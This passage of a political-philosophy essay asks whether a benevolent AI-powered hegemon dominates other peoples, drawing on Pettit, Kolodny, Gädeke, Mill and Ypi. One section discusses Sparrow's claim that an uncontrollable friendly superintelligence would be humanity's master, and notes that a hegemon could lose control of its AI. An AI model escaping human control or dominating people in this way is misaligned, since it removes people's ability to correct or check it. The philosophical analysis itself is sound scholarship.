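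Under this test, if a leak proved that a hegemon would never punish any country, and cabinets then revived plans they had shelved, its power had been dominating them. But if everyone had known for a century that it was harmless, the leak would change nothing, and the hegemon would pass the test without losing any power. Republicans who adopt the test may therefore have to give up premise 2 for the most trusted hegemons. Critics also object that the possibilities we can safely ignore are just very improbable ones, which would bring republicans back to Carter's view. They also describe a depressed, terminally ill woman whose husband could stop her from leaving the house. Everyone knows that she doesn't want to leave, so nobody would act differently on learning that he would let her go, yet he still has her in his power.

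### Power and inferiority

Kolodny (2025), in *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation*, calls concern about domination an "unstable amalgam" of two other concerns. People want to be protected against invasion and not to rank beneath anyone in a social hierarchy. A reliably kind hegemon might satisfy the first concern as fully as anyone could reasonably ask, but whether it satisfies the second depends on who ranks above whom.

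Niko Kolodny, a philosopher at Berkeley, had developed the complaint about rank in his 2023 book *The Pecking Order*, where he calls it subordination. Pettit's 2026 paper is a reply to the book. As Pettit presents the view, one person may subordinate another by having power over him, by having more power over third parties, or by enjoying an undeserved higher status. But the difference has to show up in how they deal with each other, whether because the stronger person uses his power or welcomes having it, or because the weaker one submits to it. Kolodny also allows for what he calls tempering factors. A difference in power is less objectionable, or not objectionable at all, if it is brief, narrow in scope or easy to escape, but a hegemon's power over other peoples would be none of these.

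Pettit thinks the difference between subordination and domination counts in favour of the republican complaint. In Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, law and custom give Torvald power over his wife, Nora. If Torvald is full of goodwill, doesn't use the power and even regrets having it, he has done enough to end her subordination, but he still dominates her because she needs his permission. Nora could also help end her subordination by cultivating indifference or defiance, and if subordination is an evil, she would seem to have some duty to do so. Pettit finds this a surprising thing to ask of the weaker party. Applied to a hegemon, the same reasoning would imply that Icelanders were subordinated partly because they were too impressed by it.

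Torvald may not be able to end Nora's subordination as easily as Pettit suggests. On Kolodny's account, which Pettit quotes, submission is enough for subordination even if the stronger person does nothing, and submission includes feeling grateful that someone has not used their power. Torvald can stop giving orders, but he cannot stop Nora from being grateful that he has. A hegemon would have the same problem, because a foreign minister who thanked it for its restraint would be submitting in a small way, at least if this counts as one person submitting to another.

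That last condition is a serious obstacle, because Kolodny thinks only individual people can be inferior or superior to one another. On his account, the hegemon as a state cannot subordinate the Icelandic people, or even a single Icelander. Icelanders could complain only about the individuals behind it. Kolodny takes this approach to a state's power over its own citizens, since the state is in the end "other people" with robes and badges. He argues that officials need not be their citizens' superiors if, among other things, they use their power for impersonal reasons and every citizen has an equal chance to influence what they do, so that no citizen can point to anyone with a greater say.

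This reasoning works against the hegemon if it is extended to foreigners. An Icelander subject to the hegemon's power could complain that each of its voters had a say in how it used that power while she had none. Kolodny leaves open whether equal influence is strictly necessary, so kind and conscientious officials might still satisfy him. His account gives individuals a fairly strong complaint against a hegemon that governs them for their own good without giving them a say, and a much weaker one against a hegemon that doesn't use its power and dislikes having it.

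Pettit denies that the republican complaint is a confused version of Kolodny's. Slavery and caste are wrong in so many ways that they can serve as examples of both complaints. But Pettit argues that words such as "master" and "servitude" refer to power, and that a slave's chief grievance is surely being at someone's mercy, while the low rank that follows from it is a lesser one. Kolodny also accuses republicans of worrying about merely possible worlds. Pettit replies that being in somebody's power is a fact about the actual world, even though we describe the power by saying what its holder could do.

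### A friendly superintelligence and a friendly state

Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies Pettit's ideas to superintelligent AI. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said that if we were lucky, such machines might keep us as pets. Many people who worry about superintelligence hope to solve the problem by making it friendly. Sparrow points out that even a kind owner's pets are free to run about the house only for as long as the owner likes.

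Sparrow considers several ways in which a friendly AI might leave us free. It could ask us what we wanted and then do it, like a good civil service. But citizens can, as a last resort, overthrow a government that stops listening to them, and on the usual assumptions nobody could overthrow a superintelligence. Its makers could instead design it so that it never wanted to harm us. Sparrow admits that this case stretches republican intuitions to their limits, but still thinks we would be its subjects, because it could harm us if it wanted to. We would be free only if it *could not* come to want to. He doubts that anyone could build in such a limit, or that a machine with fixed desires would really be an agent. We would also be stuck with its fixed idea of our interests if that idea turned out to be wrong. He concludes that people who expect superintelligence should reconsider doing AI research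 at all.

In *Freedom, AI and God*, Luck (2024) replies that this argument proves too much. If we should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist because it could interfere with us uncontrollably, we should not want God to exist either. God would be at least as powerful and good as the machine, and we could neither remove God from power nor easily look God in the eye as an equal. Anyone who would welcome a perfectly good God must therefore reject one of Sparrow's premises. Luck also doubts that limits on what a being can want stop it from being an agent, since most people cannot want to torture a child for fun and are still agents.

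Luck's comparison doesn't show that a benevolent master leaves us undominated, because someone could accept that God would dominate us and be glad of it. Luck also considers whether the loss of freedom would be bad. If it wouldn't be, that would be a reason to doubt premise 3, which says that domination wrongs people, but not premise 2.

The comparison is much weaker when the master is a state. Luck uses the philosopher Richard Swinburne's conception of God, a being that is good by nature because it knows what is best and nothing can tempt it to do anything else. No government is good by nature, and every government is eventually replaced by another. Someone could therefore hope that God exists and still consistently object to American or Chinese hegemony. The people who run a hegemon are also the moral equals of those they have power over. Dogs may have no claim to an equal say in the household,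 and perhaps we would have no such claim against a mind that was wiser than ours in every way, but Kenyans don't have that reason to defer to Americans.

Unlike a superintelligence, a state can sometimes be restrained by its own voters and courts. This makes abuse less likely, which is what matters on Carter's view, but it gives foreigners no control. A slave whose master needs his wife's consent to use the whip is safer than most slaves, but he is still a slave. A state can also agree to let foreigners check it, whereas Sparrow's machine could throw off any limit that humans tried to impose. If a hegemon lost control of its AI, the AI would dominate the hegemon along with everyone else.

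### Which versions of premise 2 survive

A slightly narrower version of premise 2 would avoid Simpson's objection. It would say that a people lives under domination when an existing, organised agent knows that it can interfere at will in the people's central choices, and could do so with impunity, whether or not it ever does. This excludes the cases of the sleeping husband and of coalitions that nobody has thought of forming. An AI hegemon would be among the clearest cases of domination under this definition.

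People who think freedom depends only on what others prevent, or are likely to prevent, will not accept even the narrower premise as a claim about freedom, and no argument considered here compels them to. They can still accept the weaker premise that AI hegemony makes other peoples less free to the extent that the hegemon, or whoever inherits its power, would be likely to block what they tried to do. This premise supports a real complaint against any actual state, because nobody knows who will govern it in thirty years. But the complaint weakens as the hegemon becomes more trustworthy, and it disappears if the hegemon is perfectly reliable.

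Kolodny's complaint also still holds, but it is a complaint that individuals have, and it depends partly on how the hegemon's officials behave and how everyone else responds to them. So it cannot support the claim that hegemony wrongs other peoples however benevolent it is. Only the republican premise can support that claim, and those who rely on it must believe that needing permission is bad even when one is certain to get it.

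## From free persons to free peoples

According to Premise 3, dominating a people wrongs its members. This is harder to show than that dominating a slave wrongs the slave, because a hegemon that left Portugal alone would leave each Portuguese citizen free to work, vote and argue much as before. Portugal itself has no feelings. Pettit cares about the domination of states only because of what it does to individuals, and Kolodny thinks that only natural persons can be anyone's inferiors. So anyone who objects to hegemony on Portugal's behalf has to explain how it affects individual citizens.

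### How outside power reaches each citizen

Pettit's *The Globalized Republican Ideal* starts with a state's power over its own citizens. Like the benevolent colonial government, a state may protect its citizens well against one another and still dominate them, unless they control it.

Pettit thinks that people who argue with one another for long enough come to share certain standards, such as free speech and the rule of law, and that they control the state if they can force it to keep to those standards. Control cannot mean that every law suits every citizen, because citizens disagree, or that the majority always gets its way, because a permanent religious or ethnic minority would then live under someone else's will. Pettit's "tough-luck test" for control is whether you can reasonably put an unwelcome decision, such as building a prison in your neighbourhood, down to bad luck instead of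 a hostile or partial will.

The argument about outsiders then takes four steps.

1. Citizens are free only if they control the state that rules them.
2. If outsiders can block or penalise the state's decisions at will, its citizens do not fully control it.
3. The state passes the outsiders' power on to its citizens, through the laws it makes and the laws it dares not make.
4. So each citizen is to some extent subject to the outsiders' will.

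Suppose Uruguay has to put a large, noisy data centre in one of two towns. Normally the residents of the chosen town would have to accept the decision as bad luck, since one town had to lose. But if an AI hegemon can interfere in Uruguay whenever it chooses, the residents may suspect that the ministry picked their town to please the hegemon's embassy. Even if the embassy had no opinion, they can't put the decision down to bad luck, because the ministers had good reason to consider what a foreign government might want, and Uruguayans can't vote that government out.

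Pettit makes an exception for constraints that a state accepts voluntarily, such as by signing a treaty. If Uruguay limits its fishing in return for its neighbours doing the same, its citizens have not lost control, because their own government made the bargain and they can punish it at the next election. In *On the Uses of Republican Theory*, Enroth quotes a similar idea from the historian Quentin Skinner, that a free state can act on the general will of its citizens because it depends on nobody else's will.

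A single Uruguayan could lose much to an AI hegemon, even though she is one voter among more than two million and her share of control was already tiny. When she loses an election, she loses to people who have exactly as much say as she has and who will live under the same laws, whereas the hegemon is a government that never has to ask for her vote. This difference matters more than the size of her share. Her loss also depends on how many decisions the outsider can interfere with. A foreign power that could only veto satellite launches would take little from her, but an AI hegemon could interfere with most of what her parliament votes on.

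The argument relies on premise 2, so someone who agrees with Carter will say that Uruguayans lose control only to the extent that the hegemon is likely to block their decisions.

### What people can only do together

Gädeke (2016), in *The Domination of States*, connects the state's position with that of its members in another way. An orchestra can choose to play Mahler's Fifth Symphony, but no violinist can make that choice alone. If a sponsor can veto any programme, the players lose some control over what they play together, even if each can still play whatever she likes at home. A people also makes choices that no citizen could make alone, such as whether to have free health care. A foreign power that can block those choices at will dominates the citizens in what they do together, even if it leaves their private lives alone.

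Gädeke uses the work of Pettit and the philosopher Christian List to avoid the apparent need for a group mind that exists apart from the members. They start from a puzzle about voting. Suppose three ministers must decide whether to buy a foreign AI system for the country's hospitals. They agree that they should buy it only if it is both safe and affordable, and they vote as follows.

| Minister | Is it safe? | Is it affordable? | Should we buy it? |
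|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Finance | Yes | No | No |
| Justice | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each minister is consistent, but a cabinet that followed the majority on every question would declare the system safe and affordable and then refuse to buy it. To act rationally, the cabinet needs a way to notice and settle such conflicts, and it may buy a system that two of its three members opposed. Its decision depends on the ministers' opinions but isn't just the sum of them. In this sense, some decisions belong to the group, and an outsider can have power over them.

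Gädeke thinks individuals still have the complaint, but as members. In her view, domination is more than a misfortune for them because it deprives them of their standing, which she, following Pettit, considers the worst thing about it. People who depend on a master cannot speak freely, and others stop treating what they say as worth hearing. If a Portuguese minister praised the hegemon's trade plan, for example, nobody could tell whether she meant it. Even if she did, her citizens would have lost a spokesperson whom others could take at her word.

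### Which choices a people can claim

Pettit models a people's sovereign liberties on the basic liberties of individuals. Sovereign liberties are the choices that all peoples could make for themselves at the same time, and he thinks each people should be protected in making them. They would presumably include taxing software and running schools.

Pettit doesn't give a full list of sovereign liberties, but he does exclude some. No people has a sovereign liberty to interfere with another by military, economic or diplomatic means, except perhaps in retaliation. Nor may a people take more than its share of common goods such as fish stocks, or unilaterally add to common dangers such as climate change and antibiotic-resistant bacteria. States also have no liberty to oppress their own citizens. These liberties are much narrower than those of the Westphalian order, which let princes do more or less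 as they wished at home.

Even with these limits on what peoples have a right to choose, the hegemon would have the power to block choices that they do have a right to make. This would be true even if it did nothing except stop invasions and prevent laboratories from releasing deadly viruses, and so blocked only choices that no people had a right to make.

Someone also has to decide where the limits are. Suppose a poor country wants to build coal-fired power stations because it has no other cheap electricity. Reasonable governments disagree about whether this is a fair use of the atmosphere or a one-sided contribution to climate change. Pettit expects peoples to settle such questions through long debate and compromise, and he wants international law to protect the result. A hegemon could settle them alone. Its answers might be fair, but other peoples would have only as much freedom as it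 thought they should have.

The straight-talk test, Pettit's counterpart to the eyeball test, requires that the representatives of different peoples can deal frankly with one another. They may bargain hard and strategically, but none of them should have to talk like a supplicant or be entitled to talk like a master. Pettit admits that this test is less vivid than the eyeball test. It is also harder to apply, because diplomats are expected to be polite, and politeness can easily pass for deference.

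Suppose Kenya's health minister discovers that a foreign intelligence agency has copied the country's patient records. She would complain loudly in public if the agency were Tanzanian, but if it belonged to the hegemon, she might raise the matter in private and begin by thanking its officials for their support. Even if a benevolent hegemon sincerely told her that it welcomed criticism, she would have good reason to watch her tone, because she would have no protection if it or its next government stopped welcoming it.

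### Peoples who do not control their state

An awkward consequence of Pettit's argument is that outsiders who control a dictatorship take no control away from its citizens if those citizens have none.

As Gädeke explains, Pettit gives a full claim against outside domination only to representative states, which are fit to speak for their people because their people can control them. Pettit seems willing to include some undemocratic governments if they work well and don't oppress anyone. States that oppress their citizens, or cannot provide basic services, have no such claim of their own. He says it would be "madness" to make their independence an ideal, because this could license mass murder. But he also holds that every people has a claim against outside domination, however its state is organised.

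Gädeke argues that he cannot easily hold both views. She imagines a small country, A, under a brutal dictator and a far stronger neighbour, B. Guerrillas overthrow the dictator and try to build a free state. They cannot change the balance of power with B, so they can build only the kind of state that B likes or doesn't care about. The people of A were already in this position under the dictator. They had no say in what their government did, but they could still take it over and remake it. Gädeke calls this their constitutive power, and she concludes that anyone who dominates a state, even a dictatorship, dominates its people in this respect.

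This power may be worth little under a competent dictator. If his police use AI to read every message and identify every protester, the people of A may have no realistic chance of taking over the state. B's veto over their future constitution would then take away a power they could not have used anyway, and B might be the only one able to give them a chance to use it. Gädeke's argument does not require their chances to be good, because she asks whose permission they would need if they succeeded. But the worse their chances are, the less they lose from B's power and the more they may gain from it.

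Another reason Pettit gives for protecting oppressive states less is that dominating them may leave their citizens less dominated overall. Cécile Laborde and Miriam Ronzoni, republican theorists of international politics, agree that this could happen in exceptional cases. Gädeke answers that the gains and losses are hard to add up. A dictatorship may still enforce contracts and keep the currency stable, which protects its citizens against powerful foreign companies. She also cites critics of democracy promotion, who argue that elections introduced under foreign pressure have often strengthened the elites already in charge.

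Her more important objection is that if the stronger state decides by itself whether its domination would do more good than harm, it already has the kind of power that needed justifying. She also thinks Pettit's reasoning confuses domination with interference. A state can interfere once, for a purpose, and then stop, but domination is a continuing relationship that the stronger state cannot start for a rescue and end afterwards. She says interference may be justified if institutions that the affected peoples share can control it.

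### A democracy, a dictatorship and a failed state

On both Pettit's and Gädeke's accounts, a democracy such as Uruguay has a full claim against an AI hegemon, because its citizens control their state and would lose some of that control.

The hegemon could bring down a dictator without sending soldiers, by publishing his generals' messages and freezing the accounts he uses to pay his police. On Pettit's view, the dictator's state would have no standing to object. But Pettit puts conditions on such interventions. The burdens they place on others must be acceptable, and widely recognised standards such as established human rights must support them. States should also carry them out jointly, because a single benefactor might leave the people it helped dependent on its goodwill. A hegemon that acted alone would fail this last condition, even if its motives were good.

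So the disagreement between Pettit and Gädeke matters less here than it would for an ordinary intervention. Both would worry that, after the dictator fell, the citizens would write their constitution knowing that the state that had removed him could remove their new government as easily. They differ more about a hegemon that has this power but leaves the dictator alone. Gädeke thinks it already dominates the dictator's subjects, because they could remake their state only with its permission. Pettit can say that the subjects have a claim as a people, but his argument about lost control does little to explain why. Gädeke's account is better here, although people in a prison camp might reasonably care far more about getting out than about who could veto their next constitution.

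The government of a failed state might be unable to stop a famine or collect taxes. A benevolent hegemon's AI could plan food deliveries, run the hospitals' records and detect theft from the treasury, perhaps better than any government the country has had. Pettit wants outsiders to help in such cases, but he says that the help should aim to get the state working again instead of leaving it dependent. One test is therefore whether the country could run its own hospitals and treasury if the hegemon left. If its officials had learned only how to ask the hegemon's systems for answers, the hegemon would dominate the country even though it had ended the famine.

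Gädeke thinks that peoples have a claim to help of this kind, so it should not depend on a donor's generosity. The money should be secure, and the recipients should be able to contest how donors spend it. She points out that when foreign lenders can demand new institutions in return for urgent loans, they take over part of a people's power to design its own institutions. A failed state has little control left to lose and many institutions to rebuild, so whoever supplies the help may shape the country for generations.

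If Gädeke is right, premise 3 covers every people, including those whose governments have no claim to speak for them. On their own, Pettit's four steps support the premise only for peoples who have some control over their state.

### States that are free only on paper

In *How Should Republicans Conceive of Solidarity Beyond Borders?*, Ronzoni (2024) restates her and Laborde's view that legal independence and the absence of open interference are not enough to make a state free. A country may hold regular elections while outsiders effectively settle its most important policies. She borrows the term "post-democracy" for such countries, where governments try so hard to look responsible to foreign investors that they stop representing their voters properly. A company that might move its factories abroad doesn't need to threaten anyone, because governments lower their labour standards or taxes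 in anticipation.

An AI hegemon could hollow out a state in the same way if its parliament debated only policies that the hegemon seemed unlikely to mind. Ronzoni's remedy is for states to agree on common rules rather than isolate themselves. These rules, such as limits on the movement of capital, would give each state more room to make its own choices.

Her examples raise a problem for theories in which domination always requires someone who dominates. Suppose twenty small countries all want data centres, and each cuts its taxes because it fears that the others will. They all end up with too little revenue to pay for AI of their own, although no company or government planned this. In *Domination and Global Political Justice*, Buckinx, Trejo-Mathys and Waligore call oppression "structural" when it results from the overlapping and perhaps unintended effects of many agents.

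Mark Rigstad argues that Pettit's law of peoples cannot deal with such cases because it requires an identifiable agent who dominates others deliberately or through negligence. Pettit does mention structural domination, but he defines it as living under arrangements that make it easier for some agents to dominate others. He adds that fighting those arrangements will often be the right place to start. His definition covers a chip market that lets one government cut off everyone else, but it covers the twenty countries only if somebody gains power over them as a result.

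Rigstad's criticism does little to weaken premise 3, because an AI hegemon is an identifiable agent. It is more relevant to what would happen if the hegemon lost its power. The twenty countries would still be cutting their taxes, and their citizens would still have little say over the result. Someone who thinks of domination only as having a master could easily overestimate how much freedom those citizens had gained.

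Rigstad also complains that Pettit treats peoples as more separate, and states as more self-sufficient, than they are. The Sámi, for example, live in Norway, Sweden, Finland and Russia. Since Pettit defines a people by the state that rules it, they belong to four peoples, unless their own institutions count as a rudimentary state. Buckinx and colleagues count colonising states' rule over indigenous peoples as a standard case of domination. If a hegemon stopped dominating Norway, the Sámi there would escape one outside power but still live under a state in which they are a small minority. Under Pettit's theory, Norway must not dominate its minorities, but the Sámi have no separate voice among peoples.

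### Republicans who look beyond the state

Some republicans conclude that states are the wrong place to start. Meine (2021), in *Free states for free citizens!?*, divides the field into internationalists, such as Pettit, Laborde and Ronzoni, who treat the state as the only setting in which citizens can be free, and cosmopolitans, such as James Bohman and José Luis Martí. The cosmopolitans want people to deliberate and decide in more flexible ways across borders, or even in a world federation. Martí argues for a highly decentralised global republic.

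Pettit replies on practical grounds that if one state dissolved itself, another would take over its territory, and that all states are very unlikely to agree to dissolve together. He therefore assumes that many states will remain, though he allows that people might be freer with no states or with only one. Ronzoni has a more principled objection to a global republic. She thinks people can keep control of a government only if it is fairly close to them, its decisions are reasonably easy to follow, and enough citizens are watching. Tóth (2025) argues in *Why Civic Republicanism Remains a Statist Theory* that the debate has concentrated too much on what non-domination implies and neglected the traditional republican belief that free institutions need virtuous and patriotic citizens. On that view, a world republic would have trouble finding enough people who cared about it.

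Meine looks for a position in between, with several kinds of self-governing bodies at several levels, not all of them states. That might suit the Sámi better than Pettit's scheme does.

The cosmopolitans' disagreement with Pettit doesn't help a hegemon, because a global republic would answer to everyone in it, while a hegemon answers at most to its own citizens. Their approach also suggests a more direct argument for premise 3. Ronzoni, although she defends states, says that everybody has a right not to be dominated by anybody else, and this right doesn't depend on being represented by a state. Gädeke similarly distinguishes "transnational" domination of individuals across borders from "international" domination of states.

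AI could make transnational domination much more common. A hegemon able to break into any computer could read a Kenyan journalist's notes or lock her out of her bank account without going through the Kenyan government. She would have a complaint about this power even if the hegemon never used it and never interfered with the Kenyan state's decisions. A dictator's subject could make the same complaint, because it doesn't depend on whether his government represents him.

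## Self-government against better rulers

According to the self-determination objection, a people has a right to govern itself even if outsiders would govern it better. In the Gold Coast, the British colony that became Ghana, the independence leader Kwame Nkrumah ran a newspaper with the motto "We prefer self-government with danger to servitude in tranquillity." Someone who held this view could admit that British officials ran the railways well and still object to British rule.

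The complaint about self-government usually comes with the complaint about domination, but each can arise without the other. Suppose a foreign state secretly gains the ability to shut down Uruguay's banks and power stations but never uses it. Because Uruguayans don't know this, no minister changes a law to suit the foreign state. On the republican view, the foreign state dominates Uruguay. But Uruguayans still make every decision they made before, and for their own reasons. A republican would add that they do so only with the foreign state's permission, but this repeats the complaint about domination.

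Laura Valentini's *On the Distinctive Procedural Wrong of Colonialism* (2015) provides a starting point for the opposite case. In her example, Sweden peacefully takes over Canada without asking, governs it reasonably justly and gives Canadians the same political rights as everyone else in the new union. Canadians outnumber Swedes about four to one and could soon outvote their new rulers, so the case is clearer if Canada takes over Sweden. Ten million Swedes then become full citizens of a union of about fifty million people. Suppose its courts protect them and they get their way in its parliament as often as anyone else. Canada had unchecked power over them on the day of the takeover, but nobody does now. Even so, the Swedes no longer decide as a body how to run Swedish schools, and nobody asked them whether they wanted to join.

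An AI hegemon might do something much milder than either takeover, such as supplying other countries with medicine, security and advice while leaving their governments in place. Whether this violates anyone's right to self-government depends on what the right is based on.

### Mill on peoples who were not ready

Both sides of this argument can quote John Stuart Mill. In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill held that nobody may force adults to do something just because it is good for them. He made exceptions for children and for peoples he called "barbarians", whom a despot could legitimately govern if the despot aimed to improve them and succeeded. The second exception ended once a people could improve through free and equal discussion, which Mill thought all the nations he was concerned with in the book had long been able to do.

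Mill's exception applies only to peoples who can't learn from argument. A defender of benevolent hegemony therefore can't extend it to every other people just because they may look like beginners next to a state with superhuman AI. Kenyans, who have newspapers, universities and elections, can learn from argument, and that would remain true however good another country's machines became.

In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), Mill applied the exception to the British Empire. He thought Britain's American and Australian colonies were "ripe" for representative government and India was not. He considered foreign rule over India legitimate if it did more than any other government would to help Indians advance. He argued that a good native despot was a rare accident, whereas a more advanced country ought to be able to supply good rulers one after another. Mill was not a neutral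 judge, since he had spent 35 years working for the East India Company, which governed much of India until 1858.

Mill then badly weakened his own argument. The government of one people by another, he wrote, "does not and cannot exist". He argued that British voters knew too little about India to tell whether officials were running it well. When they took an interest, they tended to push their own ideas, such as Bible lessons in government schools, or to back British settlers, who had friends and newspapers at home. Even their sympathy for Indians often went to landlords and deposed tyrants, who could get a hearing in Parliament when the people they had exploited could not. Mill concluded that making rulers answer to somebody other than the governed was as likely to do harm as good. His remedy was to leave India to a permanent body of trained officials who had no duty except to the governed,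 much like the East India Company, where he had worked.

An AI hegemon could overcome some of these difficulties. Its systems could read every Kenyan newspaper and take complaints in Kikuyu from farmers who have no lobbyists. But even with better information, the hegemon's leaders would still need to please their own voters to win the next election. If one of the hegemon's drug companies wanted to charge Kenya more, the company's workers could vote in that election, but Kenyan patients could not. A benevolent hegemon would by definition resist such pressure, so Mill's point shows how much we assume when we call a hegemon benevolent, not that a benevolent hegemon's rule would be bad.

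Mill's account of the self-governing colonies is closer to a hegemon that leaves local governments in place. These colonies ran their own internal affairs and could tax British goods, but Britain alone decided on war and peace, and they had to follow. Mill admitted that this was unequal but rejected a shared parliament, asking how an Englishman would like to depend on an assembly in which Canadians, Australians and South Africans held two-thirds of the seats. Canadians could have asked the same question about Westminster. To make up for the inequality, he wanted Britain to pay much of the cost of defending the colonies and to open every government post in the empire to colonists. He also thought the colonies should be free to leave if, after giving the union a full trial, they deliberately wished to. A modern hegemon could similarly pay for Kenya's cyber defence and let a Kenyan run the hegemon's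 AI agency, but Kenya would still have no vote on whether to go to war.

### Independence without an exam

A century after Mill, the UN General Assembly's *Declaration on the Granting of Independence to Colonial Countries and Peoples* (Resolution 1514, 1960) rejected his exception. It declared that a colony's poverty, poor schooling or political inexperience should not be a "pretext" for delaying its independence. It also declared that all peoples have a right to self-determination, and called for immediate steps to transfer all powers to the peoples of the colonies without conditions. No country voted against it, although the United States and the main colonial powers abstained.

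The demand for immediate and unconditional transfer ruled out even an honest assessment of whether a people was ready. The delegates were therefore condemning more than insincere talk of unreadiness, though the word "pretext" might suggest otherwise.

The Belgian Congo was a hard case for the delegates. It had become independent that June with only a handful of university graduates. Its army mutinied within days, and by December the country was breaking apart. Someone who agreed with Mill could reasonably have said that the Congo needed more time. But Belgium had ruled it for half a century and had educated very few Congolese beyond primary school. If independence had to wait for readiness, a colonial power could prolong its rule by preparing its subjects badly, and it would also decide when they were ready.

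Resolution 1514 does little to directly constrain a hegemon that leaves governments in place, since such a hegemon would have no formal powers to hand over. Nkrumah, who led Ghana to independence in 1957, thought foreign control had already taken this form. In *Neo-Colonialism* (1965), he described states that had all the outward signs of sovereignty while outsiders directed their economies, and through them their politics. He argued that a colonial power at least had to justify its actions at home, whereas a neocolonial power had no responsibility for the results. He was writing about powers that exploited weaker countries, which a benevolent hegemon would not do, but his complaint about outside direction would still apply to a health ministry that didn't dare ignore the hegemon's advisers.

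The political theorist Adom Getachew argues in *Worldmaking after Empire* (2019) that Nkrumah, Julius Nyerere of Tanzania, Michael Manley of Jamaica and others saw empire as a worldwide hierarchy that national independence alone would not remove, so they tried to build an international order without domination. They first established self-determination as a right at the United Nations. Some of them tried to unite new states in African and Caribbean federations, so that no member would have to depend on a former ruler. In the 1970s they campaigned for a New International Economic Order, which would have changed the rules of trade and finance in favour of poorer countries. The federations failed, and rich countries resisted the economic programme. For the thinkers Getachew describes, the complaints about domination and self-determination are connected, because a people cannot securely govern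 itself while others have the power to stop it.

### A benevolent colonial government

Pettit's example of a benevolent colonial government helps show what the objection from self-determination adds. Pettit objects that the government's subjects have no control over it, however well it protects them. He objects to a benevolent local elite or despot for the same reason, so his argument doesn't depend on colonial officials being foreign.

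Supporters of self-determination must hold that it matters whether a people's rulers are outsiders. In 1964 Nkrumah turned Ghana into a one-party state with himself as president for life. Ghanaians then had little more control over their government than they'd had under the British, so Pettit's complaint would apply to both. If British rule also wronged them in some further way, then rule by outsiders involves a wrong that Pettit's account leaves out. Several philosophers have tried to identify that wrong, and their accounts can be tested on Pettit's colonial government, which makes the laws itself, and on the milder hegemon, which only supplies medicine, security and advice.

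### What could be wrong with good foreign rule

Andrew Altman and Christopher Heath Wellman argue in *A Liberal Theory of International Justice* (2009) that a state is legitimate if it adequately protects the human rights of its own people and respects the rights of everyone else. Legitimate states have a right to self-determination. This right belongs to the group and can't be reduced to the rights of its members. On this view, a hegemon may not overrule Portugal's health service just because the hegemon's plan would save more lives. It may offer the plan, since Portugal can decline. Pettit's colonial government also violates this right if its subjects could run a rights-respecting state without it.

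For a right against better rulers to hold, "adequately" must refer to a fixed minimum that doesn't rise with the hegemon's abilities. If adequate protection meant the best protection anyone could provide, the Portuguese would lose their right to govern themselves as soon as the hegemon switched on an AI that could prevent nine out of ten murders in Portugal. Portugal would easily meet a fixed minimum, but a failed state would not, so this account gives the people of a failed state little protection against rule by the hegemon.

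*Decolonization and Self-Determination* (Anna Stilz, 2015) compares three explanations of why the colonial powers had to leave. One is that they governed unjustly, and another is that their subjects had a right to democracy. Neither explains what would be wrong with an empire that governed fairly and gave everyone a vote. Stilz prefers the third, that people have an interest in taking part in shared political projects they value. Colonial subjects couldn't do this because others had imposed the institutions they lived under. Valentini, who follows Stilz in calling this interest "maker freedom", explains that it counts only if the institutions are at least minimally just. They must provide security, subsistence and basic freedoms such as speech, but they need not be fully democratic.

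On Stilz's view, Pettit's colonial government is wrong if its subjects can't see it as their own, and most of them probably couldn't. The hegemon is a harder case. A Portuguese nurse who gives a vaccine designed abroad still works in a health service that the Portuguese built. But suppose the health ministry asks the hegemon's AI about every budget and every hospital, and always follows the advice because it is always better. After thirty years, the Portuguese might no longer think of the health service as something they had made. They would have lost what Stilz values, but it isn't clear that the hegemon would have wronged them, since the same could happen to a country that relied on its own excellent AI.

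Lea Ypi bases the right on the terms on which peoples deal with one another. In *What's Wrong with Colonialism* (2013), she argues that even benign colonialism is wrong because it creates a political association that denies some members equal and reciprocal terms. Colonisers may deny these terms by imposing the association or by later making its rules alone. Ypi compares this to a forced marriage. If your parents marry you to a drunk, realise their mistake, and force you to leave him for a richer and kinder man, you may be much better off, but you still had no say in whom you married.

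Ypi's account also covers some hegemons that leave other governments in place. She mentions Françafrique, in which France's former African colonies are formally independent but still depend on France in almost everything. Guadeloupe and Martinique, by contrast, are still part of France, but their people are full citizens with representatives in both houses of its parliament, and Ypi thinks France is no longer doing them a colonial injustice. On this view, a hegemon that alone decided which AI systems were too dangerous for anyone to run would wrong other peoples even if it decided well. Ypi also thinks peoples who come into contact have a duty to agree on fair common rules. A country that refused to join a fair treaty on AI might therefore be acting wrongly, but the hegemon still could not justifiably force it to sign.

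Valentini objects that Ypi relies on consent without making clear whose consent she means. If every individual must consent, almost every government commits the wrong of colonialism, since most Swedes never agreed to be ruled by Sweden. If the group's consent is enough, a tyrannical state could veto a takeover that its subjects wanted. Ypi says that the wrong of denying people a say under a tyrant doesn't justify forcing them into another association without one. Valentini replies that this brings back the requirement that individuals consent.

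Valentini considers two conclusions. The first is that groups matter only because they help to secure just relations among individuals, in which case a peaceful takeover that left those relations equally just would wrong nobody. She suggests that it may still seem wrong because real takeovers are usually violent and our intuitions are trained on real cases. The second is that a takeover can harm some further interest, such as Stilz's maker freedom or an interest in not being disrespected. Jumping a queue is disrespectful in Britain because people there accept the rule of waiting one's turn. A constitution is also a set of accepted rules, and a foreign state that ignores it disrespects the people who live by it. Either interest would protect a society against takeover only if that society was reasonably just. Valentini thinks many colonised societies, like their colonisers, were not, so she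 concludes that colonialism was terrible for many reasons but involved no procedural wrong of its own.

Under her first conclusion, a colonial government would still be wrong to deny people equal status, as any government would. If the hegemon's own citizens could vote on how it used its power and its foreign subjects could not, the subjects would have an ordinary complaint about inequality. On the disrespect view, much would depend on how the hegemon helped. It could supply medicine through Portugal's parliament without disrespecting anyone, but not by making secret deals with hospitals when Portuguese law required the health minister to approve them.

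In *The Fundamental Wrong of Colonialism*, Agrawal and Buchanan (2025) focus on the colonisers' view that the colonised, like children, were incapable of managing their own affairs. They argue that this assumption made the other wrongs of colonialism easier to commit. *What Is (Fundamentally or Per Se) Wrong with Colonialism* (2026) replies that Ypi and Stilz were answering a different question, namely what is wrong with colonialism as such.

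A hegemon with superhuman AI may think that all humans, including its own citizens, are worse than its machines at running hospitals, without thinking that foreigners are inferior to its own citizens. One way to find out whether it sees foreigners as inferior is to look at who may overrule the machines. If Americans could reject an AI's plan for their schools just because they disliked it, and Kenyans could not, the hegemon would be treating Kenyans like children.

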